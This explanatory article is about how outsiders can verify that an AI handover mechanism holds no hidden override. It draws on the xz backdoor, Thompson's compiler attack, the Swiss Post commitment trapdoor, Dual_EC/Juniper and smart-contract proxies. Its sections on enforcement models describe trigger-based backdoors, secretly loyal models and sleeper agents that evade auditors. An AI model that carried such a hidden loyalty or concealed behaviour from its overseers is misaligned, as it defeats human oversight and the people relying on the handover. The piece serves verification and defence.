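# Verifying that an AI handover mechanism contains no hidden override or backdoor

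## What a handover mechanism is and where an override could hide

A handover mechanism is a technical arrangement that makes a promised transfer of control happen whether or not the party that made the promise still wants it. A company or government agency with AI far more capable than anyone else's would hold unusual power, and it might offer to hold that power only until, for example, a set date or the start of a treaty. The controlling project is the organisation that makes this promise and builds the mechanism. A verifier is any outside party that checks the mechanism, such as a rival, a government, an auditor or a member of the public. The verifier's worry is a hidden override, which is any undisclosed means by which the controlling project could stop, reverse or bypass the handover.

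Most practical experience with this kind of checking comes from outside AI: voting software, ceremonies for making cryptographic keys, and nuclear warhead inspections. More recently, auditors of language models have added to it.

### Why a project would tie its own hands

People bind themselves because others will not deal with them otherwise. *Precommitments*, an essay on promises among people and AI systems, illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man is dying of thirst in the desert, and a driver who can read faces perfectly offers him a lift in return for $1,000 on arrival in the city. If the man recalculates his interests at every step, he will have no reason to pay once he is safe. The driver can see this, and gives him the lift only if he really will pay. The essay also cites the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that nobody wants to be sued, but someone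 who can't be sued will struggle to borrow money.

A controlling project is in the hitchhiker's position. It needs things now (chips, money, a government's permission, restraint from its rivals), and in return it promises to give up control later, when it may need nothing from anyone. A court would enforce a normal contract, but only while the court and the state behind it remain stronger than the party that signed. A project with the most capable AI in the world may not be the weaker party when the handover is due, which is why a mechanism that acts without a court is appealing.

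Some handover terms may need to be settled early, although many people think lasting agreements should wait until everyone knows more. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit both sides only while both are uncertain about the future. For example, two rivals who cannot tell which of them will lead might both agree that the winner hands over to a shared board, but once one of them is clearly ahead, it has no reason to sign.

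The binding also has to be visible. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* defines commitment mechanisms as means of binding oneself to future actions in a way outsiders can believe. Its example is a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. A controlling project with a hidden override would be like a driver with a spare wheel under the seat. It would benefit from others believing it had given up control, while still being able to take control back.

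### Enforcement models, split keys and hardware locks

An enforcement model is a trained AI model meant to carry out or protect the terms of the handover. A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training, not by hand. They repeatedly feed the program examples, measure how far its outputs are from what they want, and let an algorithm adjust every weight slightly to reduce the difference. The resulting behaviour is spread across billions of numbers, and a person reading them would not find a line that states the rule "refuse the old leadership".

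Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most ambitious case for trusting such models to keep a promise in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With AGI, they claim, people could store a detailed statement of almost any set of goals without loss and build AI-staffed institutions that pursue those goals faithfully. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They argue that this is feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

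Their argument starts from storage. Digital copies do not decay like human memory or tradition, because error-correcting codes fix random damage and copies in many places survive local disasters. The harder problem is that an AI system's goals might change as it keeps learning. To prevent this, they propose resetting systems often to a state that testers know well, having many copies judge the same question and taking the majority view, and having less-exposed copies supervise the ones that have learned more. They call the storage argument solid but are less sure about giving AI systems the intended goals and keeping those goals stable, since they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. They also briefly suggest that AI built to embody a compromise could solve commitment problems between parties who distrust each other. An enforcement model is a modest version of that idea.

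The same techniques that keep an institution stable would also preserve its flaws, including any override the builder put in at the start. Error correction protects a secret instruction as well as it protects a public one, and a majority vote among copies removes random drift but not anything that every copy shares.

A split key works by arithmetic instead of trained behaviour. It depends on digital signatures. The owner of a signature scheme has two linked numbers: a private key, which produces a signature on a message, and a public key, with which anyone can confirm that the private key produced it. A threshold scheme divides the private key among several holders so that a set number of them must act together. The classic construction for five holders out of nine hides the key *s* in a curve:

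f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴

Each holder *i* receives one point, f(i). Any five points determine the curve and therefore *s*, its value at zero. Four points leave every possible value of *s* equally likely, which is exact because the scheme uses arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime. Practical systems can let five holders sign jointly without reassembling *s*. One weakness is that whoever chose the coefficients knew *s* before any of the holders did.

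A hardware lock builds the condition into the chips that run the AI. Each chip carries a public key and a clock or counter, and it stops working unless it regularly receives a licence, a short message with an expiry date and a valid signature. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends research on controls of this general kind in AI chips as a way to verify international limits on AI development.

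### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a single project leads the world in AI. To win the consent of other governments, its leaders promise that on 1 January 2031 a board of nine people from different countries and institutions will take full command of the project. This goes further than Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a project run by the US government, in which a board of technical experts would have legal power to approve or block key decisions.

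The project builds three layers. It divides a signing key among the nine members, and from the date onward a command to the AI systems is valid only if five members have signed it with their shares. 126 different groups of five could do this, and a minority of four can neither issue a command nor block one. The project also trains an enforcement model, which runs the data centres and refuses any order from the old leadership after the date. Finally, every chip needs a new licence each month, signed with the board's key.

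Each layer protects against the failure of another. If the old leadership retrained the model to obey it again, the board could withhold the licences and the chips would stop. If the old leadership seized the buildings by force, the machines inside would run for only another month. The arrangement is strong in principle, but an override could be hidden in at least five places.

One possible override is a spare copy of the key. Someone in the project who chose the coefficients, or watched a machine generate them, could have written down *s*. Copying the number leaves no mark on the original, so there is nothing to observe until someone uses the copy. Signatures made with it pass the same checks as the board's own, so it defeats all three layers together, and the model accepts the commands and the chips accept the licences.

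An override could also be a backdoor in the model. A backdoor is a hidden override built into software, hardware or a model, and its trigger is the input or circumstance, known to its maker, that activates it. The project could add training examples that teach the model to obey the old leadership whenever a message contains a particular string and to refuse, as promised, in every other conversation. The licences would not help, because the board would keep renewing them in good faith.

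The project might also keep the power to send updates. Software needs repairs, so servers and chips normally accept a new version if it carries the developer's signature. If the project's signing key still works in 2031, the project can replace the mechanism that everyone inspected with a different one, even if the model and the chips were flawless at the time of inspection.

An override could also hide in the chip's maintenance mode, which skips the normal checks so that engineers can test chips in the factory and diagnose faults later. If a sequence of signals known to the designer switches that mode on in a finished chip, the chip runs without a licence. The project could then load any model, including one never trained to refuse.

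Last, someone could keep a second copy of the weights on machines that the project never declared. Every part of the mechanism would still work, but the nine members' control of the declared system would no longer matter much, because whoever held the second copy could run it without them.

An emergency stop that everyone knows about is a declared override, not a hidden one. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson and co-authors on how a small group could use AI to seize power, recommends an off-switch for autonomous weapons that is controlled by humans and independent of the weapon's trained behaviour. Declared overrides complicate verification, since a recovery procedure and a backdoor can share most of their parts. A sensible verifier would first ask for a complete list of declared overrides, naming who can operate each.

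### Why the builder is a suspect

A project that builds a handover mechanism would probably cheat only if it had planned to from the start or had come to regret its promise. Forethought's coup report gives reasons to take both possibilities seriously. It focuses on secret loyalty, a model's trained disposition to covertly advance the interests of one party, its principal, while appearing to behave normally. The report considers government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries as possible principals, but it identifies an executive at a leading AI project as the most likely.

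Secret control of AI systems could give a leader great power. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. A leader who replaces them with AI needs far fewer human allies, and secretly loyal systems could spread through an army or a ministry before anyone detected their loyalty. The report also describes a fictional project chief who fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon, so he has his AI workforce build a backdoor into every later system. Someone like him would probably regard the backdoor as a safety measure. Leaders who have promised control to a board could come to fear the board and justify a backdoor in the same way, which seems a more realistic danger than leaders who simply want power.

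Davidson and co-authors expect that many leaders would consider seizing power only if they found themselves able to, so a check that removes the easy chance may prevent the attempt. They also say that, as of April 2025, inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system unnoticed would have been very difficult, because it took a lot of technical work by people who might talk. They argue that automating AI research changes this. Once AI systems do the development work, a chief executive could order the insertion without any other human knowing, and each generation of models could pass the loyalty on to the next. By April 2025, researchers had already built proof-of-concept "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Davidson and co-authors leave open whether detection will keep up, and they do not claim that hiding a loyalty is inherently easier than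 finding one.

All this makes the task different from ordinary security testing, where the builder and the tester want the same thing. There, the builder hands over honest documents, explains the odd parts and fixes what the tester finds. The flaws are accidents, so random or routine tests have some chance of finding them. If a fault appears on one input in 10,000, a tester who tries 30,000 random inputs has about a 95% chance of seeing it.

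A builder who plants a trigger chooses which input activates it. If that input is a random 128-bit number, which fits in 32 characters, a billion tests a second for a billion years would cover less than one ten-trillionth of the possibilities. Forethought's essay on lock-in also points out that some inputs are hard to generate but easy to recognise, such as the two prime factors of a very large number. A builder could multiply two secret primes and design the system to obey whoever supplies them. A verifier who found the product inside the system still could not work out the factors, so could not trigger the behaviour to see what it did.

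As remedies, the essay proposes supervising a model whenever it meets a kind of input nobody has tested, and examining its internal workings directly. Both suit the institution the essay has in mind, which tests its own AI with testers at least as capable as the system under test. Davidson and co-authors warn that outside auditors of a leading project, by contrast, may have weaker AI than the project and too little access to its models and data. They add that if there is only one leading project, it alone might have the skill to check its own systems, and the AI systems doing the checking might share the hidden loyalty.

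The other difficulty is that the verifier is trying to prove that no override exists. Failed searches can't prove this unless they cover everything the mechanism could do. This is a problem for honest builders too, because a project that has kept no spare key can't directly show an inspector that there isn't one, and outsiders can't tell its sincere assurances from a liar's.

### Four questions, and the limits of inspection

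A claim that a mechanism is sound bundles together several claims that need different evidence. It helps to take them one at a time:

1. Is this the object that was checked?
2. Does it do what it should?
3. Does it do nothing else?
4. Can anyone change it later?

Identity is the easiest to settle, at least for files. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, calculated by a public formula, that changes if any part of the file changes. If the auditors publish the hash of the weights they examined, anyone who holds a copy can recalculate it and compare. Davidson and co-authors recommend taking this fingerprint straight after training, saving it in several safe places and comparing it regularly. This would expose later tampering but not a trigger inserted during training, because the fingerprint would then certify the backdoored weights as genuine. Similarly, a signature shows that someone used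 a particular key to approve a message, but not who else has that key.

Tests and demonstrations can show whether the mechanism does what it should. Testers can set the clock forward to 2031, send the enforcement model an order from the old leadership, and check that it refuses. They can withhold a licence and check that a chip stops. These results are useful, but a dishonest builder would make sure to deliver them too. The trigger and the maintenance mode would go undetected in all of these demonstrations, because both concern what the mechanism does besides its job. The arithmetic about triggers applies to this extra behaviour, and checking for it requires looking inside the mechanism as well as testing it.

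A later change to the mechanism can invalidate all the other answers. An audit of the enforcement model in 2030 covers only the weights as they were in 2030. If the project keeps update authority, the power to replace or change a mechanism after someone has checked it, the verifier is back to trusting the project. But if nobody has that authority, nobody can repair the mechanism. The usual compromise is to give the authority to someone else. In the example, the board would hold it, and an update would need five signatures, like any other command.

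Good answers to all four questions would still not rule out the spare key or the second copy of the weights, because neither is part of the mechanism. A verifier has to trust both the mechanism it inspected and the surrounding conditions that make a working mechanism a real handover. Chips that stop without a licence, as designed, amount to a handover only if they are the chips that matter, nobody else can sign a licence, and the old leadership does not privately control five of the nine members. The surrounding conditions also include the terms of the handover. A mechanism that transfers command of the AI but leaves the money, staff and buildings where they were might meet its specification and still not deliver what the other governments thought they were getting.

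Inspectors can study the mechanism in detail because they can open it, measure it and in some cases prove things about it. Their knowledge of its surroundings is less exact, because it depends on witnesses who watched the key being made, records of how many machines exist and where they are, and the reputations of the people and institutions involved. A project team that wanted to cheat would do well to submit a flawless mechanism and cheat in the surroundings, where the evidence is weaker.

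Watching for violations after the handover date can make up for some of that weakness, for instance by looking for signatures that no five board members remember making. But detecting a violation helps only if someone can still act on it. A breach of an ordinary contract leaves time for a lawsuit, but if the old leadership regained command of the most capable AI in the world, the board might learn of it promptly and have no way to respond. That is why so much of the checking has to happen before the handover date.

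## Code audits: the xz backdoor and the Swiss Post voting system

A controlling project that wants outsiders to trust its mechanism could start by publishing the source code, the text that programmers write and read. Computers run a binary, a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from the source. An audit of published source can therefore fail in two ways. The binary may differ from the source that people read, which is how an attacker got a backdoor into the xz compression software in 2024. Even if the two match, the source may contain a weakness that looks like ordinary mathematics, as researchers found in the Swiss Post voting system in 2019.

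### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the extreme form of the mismatch in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), which is still the standard reference. He showed that a program can have a backdoor even though neither its own source code nor its compiler's contains any trace of one.

He began with the harmless fact that the C compiler is itself a C program, so each new compiler binary comes from an older one. Suppose programmers want C to accept the symbol \v for the vertical tab character. They first have to write into the compiler's source that \v means character number 11. After compiling that version, they can replace the 11 in the source with \v. The number no longer appears anywhere in the source, but each binary supplies it when compiling the next.

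Thompson hid a backdoor in the same way. He changed the compiler so that it recognised the source of the Unix login program and produced a login binary that also accepted a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second change that recognised the source of the compiler itself and inserted both changes into the resulting binary. He compiled this version once, installed the binary as the official compiler and deleted both changes from the source. From then on, every compiler built from the clean source contained both changes, and every login program it compiled accepted his password.

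Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He added that any program that handles other programs could hide a backdoor, even the microcode inside a processor, and that backdoors are harder to detect at lower levels. *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes by thaliaarchi, reports that Thompson did use the corrupted compiler internally. A colleague in another department noticed that the binary grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, because of a bug in the backdoor.

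When developers give inspectors both the source code of a licence-checking program and the compiler to build it with, they are asking the inspectors to accept the same arrangement.

### The xz backdoor

xz Utils is a set of compression programs included in many Linux systems. In 2021 its maintainer, Lasse Collin, was running it as an unpaid hobby. Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, traces how someone using the name Jia Tan came to share the job. Tan sent a harmless first patch in October 2021 and another in November, which happened to fix an apparent problem with reproducible builds. In the spring of 2022, people whom Cox thinks were probably inventions of the attacker began complaining on the project's mailing list about slow progress and demanding a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and that Tan might take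 on a bigger role. By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly. As The Intercept (2024) explains, Tan no longer needed anyone to approve the additions.

On 23 February 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch, Tan added some files to the public repository, which holds the project's source code and the history of every change. The files looked like damaged and undamaged samples for testing the decompression code. People can't make sense of such samples by reading them, and these contained a disguised copy of the backdoor, which did nothing until something unpacked it.

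The next day Tan published version 5.6.0 as a tarball, an archive file from which Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora build their packages. It contained a build script with lines that weren't in the repository. Those lines unpacked the backdoor and inserted it into the finished program. Release tarballs routinely include generated files that the repository lacks, so an extra script was no cause for alarm. Someone who read all the ordinary source code in the repository would have missed the script and would probably have skipped the test files.

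On several distributions, the program that handles remote logins loads part of xz indirectly. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* that the backdoor therefore let whoever held one particular private key run any command on an affected machine without logging in. Nobody without the key could trigger the backdoor, so random testing had no realistic chance of triggering it. As a precaution, Tan had also got Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source programs on masses of generated inputs, to start building xz in 2023 without a feature that the backdoor later depended on.

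Andres Freund, a database developer, found the backdoor because remote logins to his test machines were slow and used a lot of processor time. A failed login that used to take 0.3 seconds now took 0.8, because the backdoor ran a slow search through memory at start-up. Freund (2024) published his findings in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* on 29 March, five weeks after the release, and noted that he was not a security researcher. The distributions that had adopted the new version had mostly put it only into pre-release systems. A more efficient backdoor might well have reached the stable systems that businesses and governments run.

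Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, say that only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts to slip backdoors into widely used open-source projects. They propose an automatic alternative, Lily, which runs each new version of a program for ten minutes on generated inputs and records which kinds of service the program requests from the operating system. Lily raises an alarm when an input triggers a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version did not make on the same input. In their trials, it caught on average 90% of backdoored single changes and 83% of backdoored releases, with false alarms on 0.2% of safe changes and 4.3% of safe releases.

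Those numbers are good for catching an outsider who tampers with an honest project, but they wouldn't carry over to a handover mechanism. Lily looks only for backdoors added since an earlier version, and the controlling project would have written that version too. Lily also has to find an input that triggers the backdoor. Kokkonis and colleagues name three real incidents that Lily would probably have prevented, but these don't include xz, whose backdoor can be triggered only with a private key.

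### Rebuilding the program from source

A reproducible build lets anyone turn the same source code into an identical program. The developer publishes the source and a record of the tools and settings used. Outsiders run the same build on their own machines and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the program the developer distributes. If the hashes match, the developer's machine added nothing extra to the program.

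Most programs don't pass at first, usually for innocent reasons. A build tool may write the current date into the file or process its inputs in whatever order the disk returns them. Volunteers have spent years removing such differences because they can hide a malicious change.

The method has since spread widely, though unevenly. In May 2026 the Debian Release Team's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now blocks new packages from entering its next version if outsiders can't reproduce them, and blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. According to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, the rebuilding service was already reproducing over 98% of builds when the rule began. Most other recent figures come from research papers summarised in the monthly reports of Reproducible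 Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work.

| Collection | What the researchers rebuilt | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian's next version | Packages, using recorded build conditions | Over 98% identical | Linuxiac |
| Nix | Its package collection over a decade | Up to 93% identical, in 2024 | Reproducible Builds, June 2026 |
| F-Droid, Android apps | 18,904 app versions that had once been reproducible | 83% still built; 94% of those identical | Reproducible Builds, July 2026 |
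| PyPI, Python packages | 12,180 popular releases, with two rebuilding tools | 15.4% and 19.1% of rebuilds identical | Reproducible Builds, July 2026 |
| Docker images | Build recipes from 2,000 public repositories | 56% built; 2.7% of those identical without further changes | Reproducible Builds, February 2026 |

The low figure for Python matters most for AI, since much AI software relies on Python packages, but it somewhat overstates the problem. Dietrich and colleagues, who did that study, wrote a tool that ignores differences it can show to be harmless. With it, they showed that 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds made from equivalent source were equivalent to the published packages. A verifier who uses such a tool has to trust that the differences it ignores are harmless, and an adversary would look for a harmful change that it ignores.

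Software can become impossible to build as it ages. Nanni and colleagues found that missing dependencies (other software that a program needs) accounted for 76% of the F-Droid apps that no longer built. A handover mechanism inspected in 2027 and due to act in 2031 would need someone outside the project to keep copies of every tool and component, or later checkers might be unable to build it.

A user also needs a reason to trust the people doing the rebuilding. In June 2026, Reproducible Builds described a demonstration in which a Debian system can refuse any package unless a chosen number of independent rebuilders have signed a statement that they reproduced it. This is like the threshold scheme for a signing key, because a dishonest developer would have to corrupt several rebuilders.

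But no number of honest rebuilders would have helped with xz, because a build that starts from a compromised tarball reproduces the backdoor perfectly, as Lins and colleagues point out. They looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing server software depends on, and found that only 10 used the tarball that the hosting site generates directly from the repository. For nine, they couldn't tell where the code had come from. In early 2026 a message to Debian's developers, *Include git commit id and git tree id in .changes files*, reported that about 8% of the source tarballs in Debian's development version could not be proved to match the originals, and argued that this severely undermines reproducible builds.

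Josefsson (2025) considers two repairs in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*. Distributions could stop building from tarballs that differ from the repository, or developers could publish a recipe for deriving the tarball from the repository, which outsiders would run themselves. Debian now has a service called debaudit, which compares its source packages with the originals and with their repositories. Checks like these would have exposed the altered script in xz but not the test files, which were in the public repository.

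### Diverse double-compiling

Reproducible builds don't detect Thompson's attack either. If everyone rebuilds with the same corrupt compiler, they will all get the same corrupt program, with matching hashes. David Wheeler developed the standard defense, diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and his doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009).

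The verifier has a suspect compiler binary, A, and the source code that A supposedly came from. The verifier also needs a second compiler, T, written by other people. The test then goes as follows:

1. Compile A's source with A itself, and confirm that the result is identical to A. This shows that A can regenerate itself and that the build is reproducible.
2. Compile A's source with T. Call the result B.
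3. Compile A's source again, this time with B. Call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B and A will contain different machine instructions because T and A translate source code differently. But if both are faithful translations of the same source, they must produce the same output from the same input, so C should be identical to A. If A contains a Thompson backdoor, B doesn't, because T would not have inserted it. B then produces a clean C, which doesn't match A.

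T may have bugs and even backdoors, as long as it doesn't insert the matching corruption when it compiles this particular source. To defeat the test, an attacker would have had to prepare both compilers, and a verifier can make that harder by choosing T late and without telling the builder, or by repeating the test with several compilers. Wheeler also assumes that the builds are reproducible and that the computer running the test, including its operating system and comparison tool, is not part of the attack. He tried the method on real compilers, including the widely used GCC, and on a small one that deliberately contained a Thompson-style attack, which the method exposed.

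A suitable T can be hard to find because few independent compilers can handle the source of a large modern one. One possible starting point is pnut, a small C compiler presented in Laurent Huberdeau's master's thesis, which Reproducible Builds reported in February 2026. Pnut can build itself using only human-readable source and a shell, the basic command interpreter on Unix-like systems. An attacker would struggle to corrupt every shell, because there are many, written by different authors at different times.

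A successful test shows only that the compiler binary corresponds to its source. If the override is in the source itself, all these methods will carry it into the program.

### A commitment with two openings

The weakness in the Swiss Post system involved commitments, which are the digital version of sealed envelopes. A good commitment hides a value until its owner reveals it, and binds the owner to that value from the start.

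A common commitment scheme, devised by Torben Pedersen, uses two public constants, g and h, and arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number. To commit to a number m, the owner picks a random number r and publishes g^m × h^r. To open the commitment, the owner reveals m and r, and anyone can redo the calculation.

Small numbers are enough to see how it can fail. Take the prime 23, with g = 2 and h = 13. The powers of 2 run through eleven different values modulo 23 and then repeat, so exponents wrap around at 11. The owner commits to m = 3 with r = 4:

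2³ × 13⁴ = 8 × 18 = 144 = 6 (mod 23)

The published commitment is 6. Suppose, though, that the owner also chose h, and did so by calculating 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13 when divided by 23. The owner can now write the whole commitment as a power of 2, with exponent 3 + 7 × 4 = 31, or 9 after wrapping around at 11. Every pair of numbers for which m + 7r comes to 9 opens the same commitment. To pretend that it contained a 5, the owner solves 5 + 7r = 9 (mod 11), which gives r = 10. The check works:

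2⁵ × 13¹⁰ = 9 × 16 = 144 = 6 (mod 23)

So the owner can open the envelope as a 3 or a 5, whichever is convenient. The 7 is a trapdoor, a secret number that lets its holder defeat a cryptographic scheme that looks sound to everyone else.

Cheating without knowing the 7 is as hard as finding it, because anyone who had both openings could set 3 + 4t equal to 5 + 10t (mod 11) and solve for t, which gives 7. With a prime this small, a few minutes of trial and error would also reveal the 7. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, and no known method could find the exponent on existing computers in any useful time. But a person who picks the exponent first and calculates h from it already knows the trapdoor. An auditor who sees only the 13 cannot tell whether h was chosen this way.

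### The Swiss Post proof

In early 2019, Swiss Post was preparing a new version of its internet voting system, with software from the Spanish company Scytl. Voters' devices encrypted the votes. A series of servers then shuffled and re-encrypted them, so that nobody could match the output to the input and trace a decrypted vote to a voter. This would also let a dishonest server replace some votes with others, so each server had to publish a mathematical proof that its output contained the same votes as its input in a different order, without revealing the order.

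The proof depends on Pedersen-style commitments. The server commits to its shuffle, receives an unpredictable challenge and then must give answers consistent with its commitment. If the server can change the committed values after seeing the challenge, it can prove something false.

Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague reported in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (2019) that the system did not generate its commitment constants verifiably. Whoever generated them could know the exponents that connected them, as in the example with the 7. A server operator with those exponents could change votes and still produce a proof of correct shuffling that passed verification. The published source showed exactly how the system made the constants, but a reader had to understand the mathematics to see why that was a problem.

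Earlier checks had not prevented this. The accounting firm KPMG had audited the system for certification, and academic cryptographers had reviewed the protocol's models and proofs on paper. The design is secure if nobody knows the exponents, so a paper review could easily pass it even though the code broke that condition. Swiss Post also invited the public to attack the system in a four-week test in February and March 2019, but people trying to break into servers from outside were unlikely to find a flaw that only an insider could use.

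Swiss Post replied that the flaw alone did not let anyone into the system, because an attacker would also have needed control of its secured computers and help from several insiders with specialist knowledge. It said that the version then used for real votes did not include the faulty part. It also disclosed that someone had identified the error in 2017 but that Scytl had not fully corrected it, which means nobody had made sure the repair was complete.

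The point about insiders is fair as an estimate of the danger from criminals, but it doesn't help a verifier who distrusts the operator. The proofs existed so that the public would not have to rely on the honesty of the people running the servers. Similarly, a controlling project can't defend a weakness in its handover mechanism by saying that only the project could exploit it.

Lewis, Pereira and Teague found no sign that anyone had planted the flaw. They thought it was consistent with well-meaning programmers not fully understanding the protocol, but added that someone who wanted an opportunity to cheat would do best to choose a flaw that could pass for an accident. Auditors of a handover mechanism should probably expect the same difficulty proving intent, since it is much easier to show that a trapdoor was available to the builder than that the builder kept it.

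Later that March the same three researchers published another flaw, which did affect the version in use. Swiss Post withdrew that version before the next national vote in May 2019 and later took over development from Scytl. Swiss Post had at first released the code only to people who registered and accepted conditions on publishing their findings, and Lewis, Pereira and Teague worked outside that agreement. Since 2021 it has published the code and specifications publicly and paid outsiders for reporting flaws. The Swiss Federal Chancellery, which oversees the cantons' voting trials, commissions its own examiners, who have included Pereira and Teague. Three cantons resumed trials in June 2023.

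A handover mechanism could borrow several of these features, such as examiners whom the builder doesn't choose and who are free to publish. Swiss Post could take its system out of service for years while others looked for faults, but a controlling project might not do the same. If the handover date is fixed, it may arrive before the examiners have finished.

### How someone took over the Juniper override

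If a builder keeps a trapdoor as a safety measure, others may become able to use it too, as the history of the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG suggests.

Encryption needs unpredictable numbers, and in 2006 the US standards agency NIST included Dual_EC_DRBG in its recommendations for generating them. The generator uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number means adding it to itself that many times, which plays the role that powers played in the example above. At each step the generator holds a secret number s. It outputs most of the digits of sQ, then calculates sP to get its next secret number. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, then at Microsoft, pointed out that anyone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can guess the few missing digits, recover sQ and multiply it by d. This gives sP, which makes every later output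 predictable. The standard did not explain how P and Q were chosen. NIST withdrew its recommendation in 2014, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the US National Security Agency had planted a backdoor in the generator.

*SoK*, by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, lists this generator with Pedersen commitments because both need two independent constants. A number connecting the two constants always exists, and security depends on nobody knowing it.

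Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, used Dual_EC_DRBG in its NetScreen firewalls with its own Q. The company said that a second generator processed the output before anything else used it, which would have made the trapdoor useless. In December 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorised code in the firewalls' software. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues examined successive versions of that software in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016). They found that someone had replaced Juniper's Q in 2012, and that the second generator never ran because of a programming error. Whoever had chosen the new Q with its trapdoor could have decrypted private traffic passing through the firewalls just by recording it.

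The software already contained everything a backdoor needed, so the intruder only had to change one constant, Q, to take control of it. Nobody has shown that Juniper or anyone else held a trapdoor for the original Q, so the case doesn't prove that the intruder took over a deliberate override, but it does show how little work a takeover can require. A controlling project that secretly kept such a constant in its handover mechanism would expose its own AI systems to anyone who managed to swap it. Secrecy would also make the swap harder to notice, since no outsider would be watching that part of the mechanism.

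### Constants that nobody could have prepared

The usual remedy is to prevent anyone from choosing the constants. Wang and colleagues describe the standard method, which calculates g and h from a public value c using a hash function that produces valid constants. For example, g could come from hashing c with a 0 appended, and h from hashing c with a 1 appended. A number connecting g and h still exists, but no one started from it, and finding it afterwards is as hard for the builder as for anyone else.

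With the prime 23, a builder could choose h by publishing a sentence, hashing it to a number between 2 and 21, squaring that number and taking the remainder after dividing by 23. The result is always one of the eleven powers of 2. If the hash were 10, its square would be 100 and h would be 8. With primes as large as those used in practice, nobody could work out the exponent from an h chosen this way. An auditor could quickly repeat the calculation and compare the result with the constant in the code. Swiss Post's published specifications now derive the commitment constants this way.

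The public value c should also be unpredictable. If the builder can choose c freely, it can try many innocent-looking sentences and keep one whose constants suit it. This won't reveal the exponent between two large constants, because each attempt is extremely unlikely to succeed. But some schemes have rarer kinds of weak constant that only an expert would recognise. If one in a million were weak and only the builder could recognise them, it would need about a million attempts, which a laptop could make in minutes. The defence is to publish the whole procedure first and then take c from something nobody controls, such as next week's lottery numbers or a random value produced jointly by several parties who distrust each other.

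Hashing can't produce the constants for every scheme. Some schemes need constants with an internal structure that can only come from a secret number, and a builder that generates them alone can't prove afterwards that it kept no copy of the number. People have to create these constants jointly, in a ceremony where no participant ever holds the whole secret.

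## Smart contracts whose founders said they had given up control

Even if a program has clean source code, a faithful build and honestly chosen constants when it is audited, its builder may still have the authority to replace it the next day. Ethereum, a public ledger with identical copies on thousands of computers, is a good place to study that power. Founders of projects there often promise to hand control to their users, and outsiders can check much of that promise without the founders' help.

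A smart contract is a program stored on the ledger. It has a fixed address, keeps its own data and can hold money, and every computer in the network runs it the same way. Once the founders have deployed it, nobody can alter its code. Many founders who write a fund's rules into such a program have still not bound themselves as firmly as they appear to, because of a common design called the proxy pattern.

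### How a fixed program gets new rules

*Proxion* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2024) explains the proxy pattern, in which the founders split the program into two contracts. People use the address of the proxy contract, which holds the data and the money. Its data includes the address of a second contract, the logic contract, which contains the rules. When someone calls the proxy, it runs the logic contract's code on its own data. To change the rules, the founders publish a new logic contract and replace the address stored in the proxy. Users still see the same proxy address and balances. Nobody has altered the code of either contract, so the founders can truthfully call the code immutable while keeping the power to empty the fund.

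The proxy normally lets only one caller overwrite the entry. It compares the caller's address with a stored one, so whoever has the private key for the stored address holds the update authority. This key is known as an administrator key. The same kind of check guards other powers, such as pausing withdrawals or creating new tokens. *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (2021) cites a count in which at least 2.1 million of 5.8 million contracts used one popular ready-made check of this kind, but it adds that some owners can't do anything harmful with their position. Founders can give up the role by assigning it to an address for which nobody has a key.

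Many founders prefer something between full control and none. A multisig contract carries out an order only when a set number of named keys have signed it, and a committee that holds such keys for emergencies is usually called a security council. Founders can also add a delay by making another contract the administrator. That contract publishes each proposed change and blocks it for, say, ten days. During that time anyone can read the new code, and users who dislike it can withdraw their money.

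### Checking a fund that nobody is supposed to control

If the founders of a lending fund announced that they no longer controlled it, a checker would begin by compiling the published source code and comparing the result with the program on the ledger. But Chen and colleagues found published source for less than 20% of live contracts, so this check is often impossible. The standard advice is to avoid proxies without published source.

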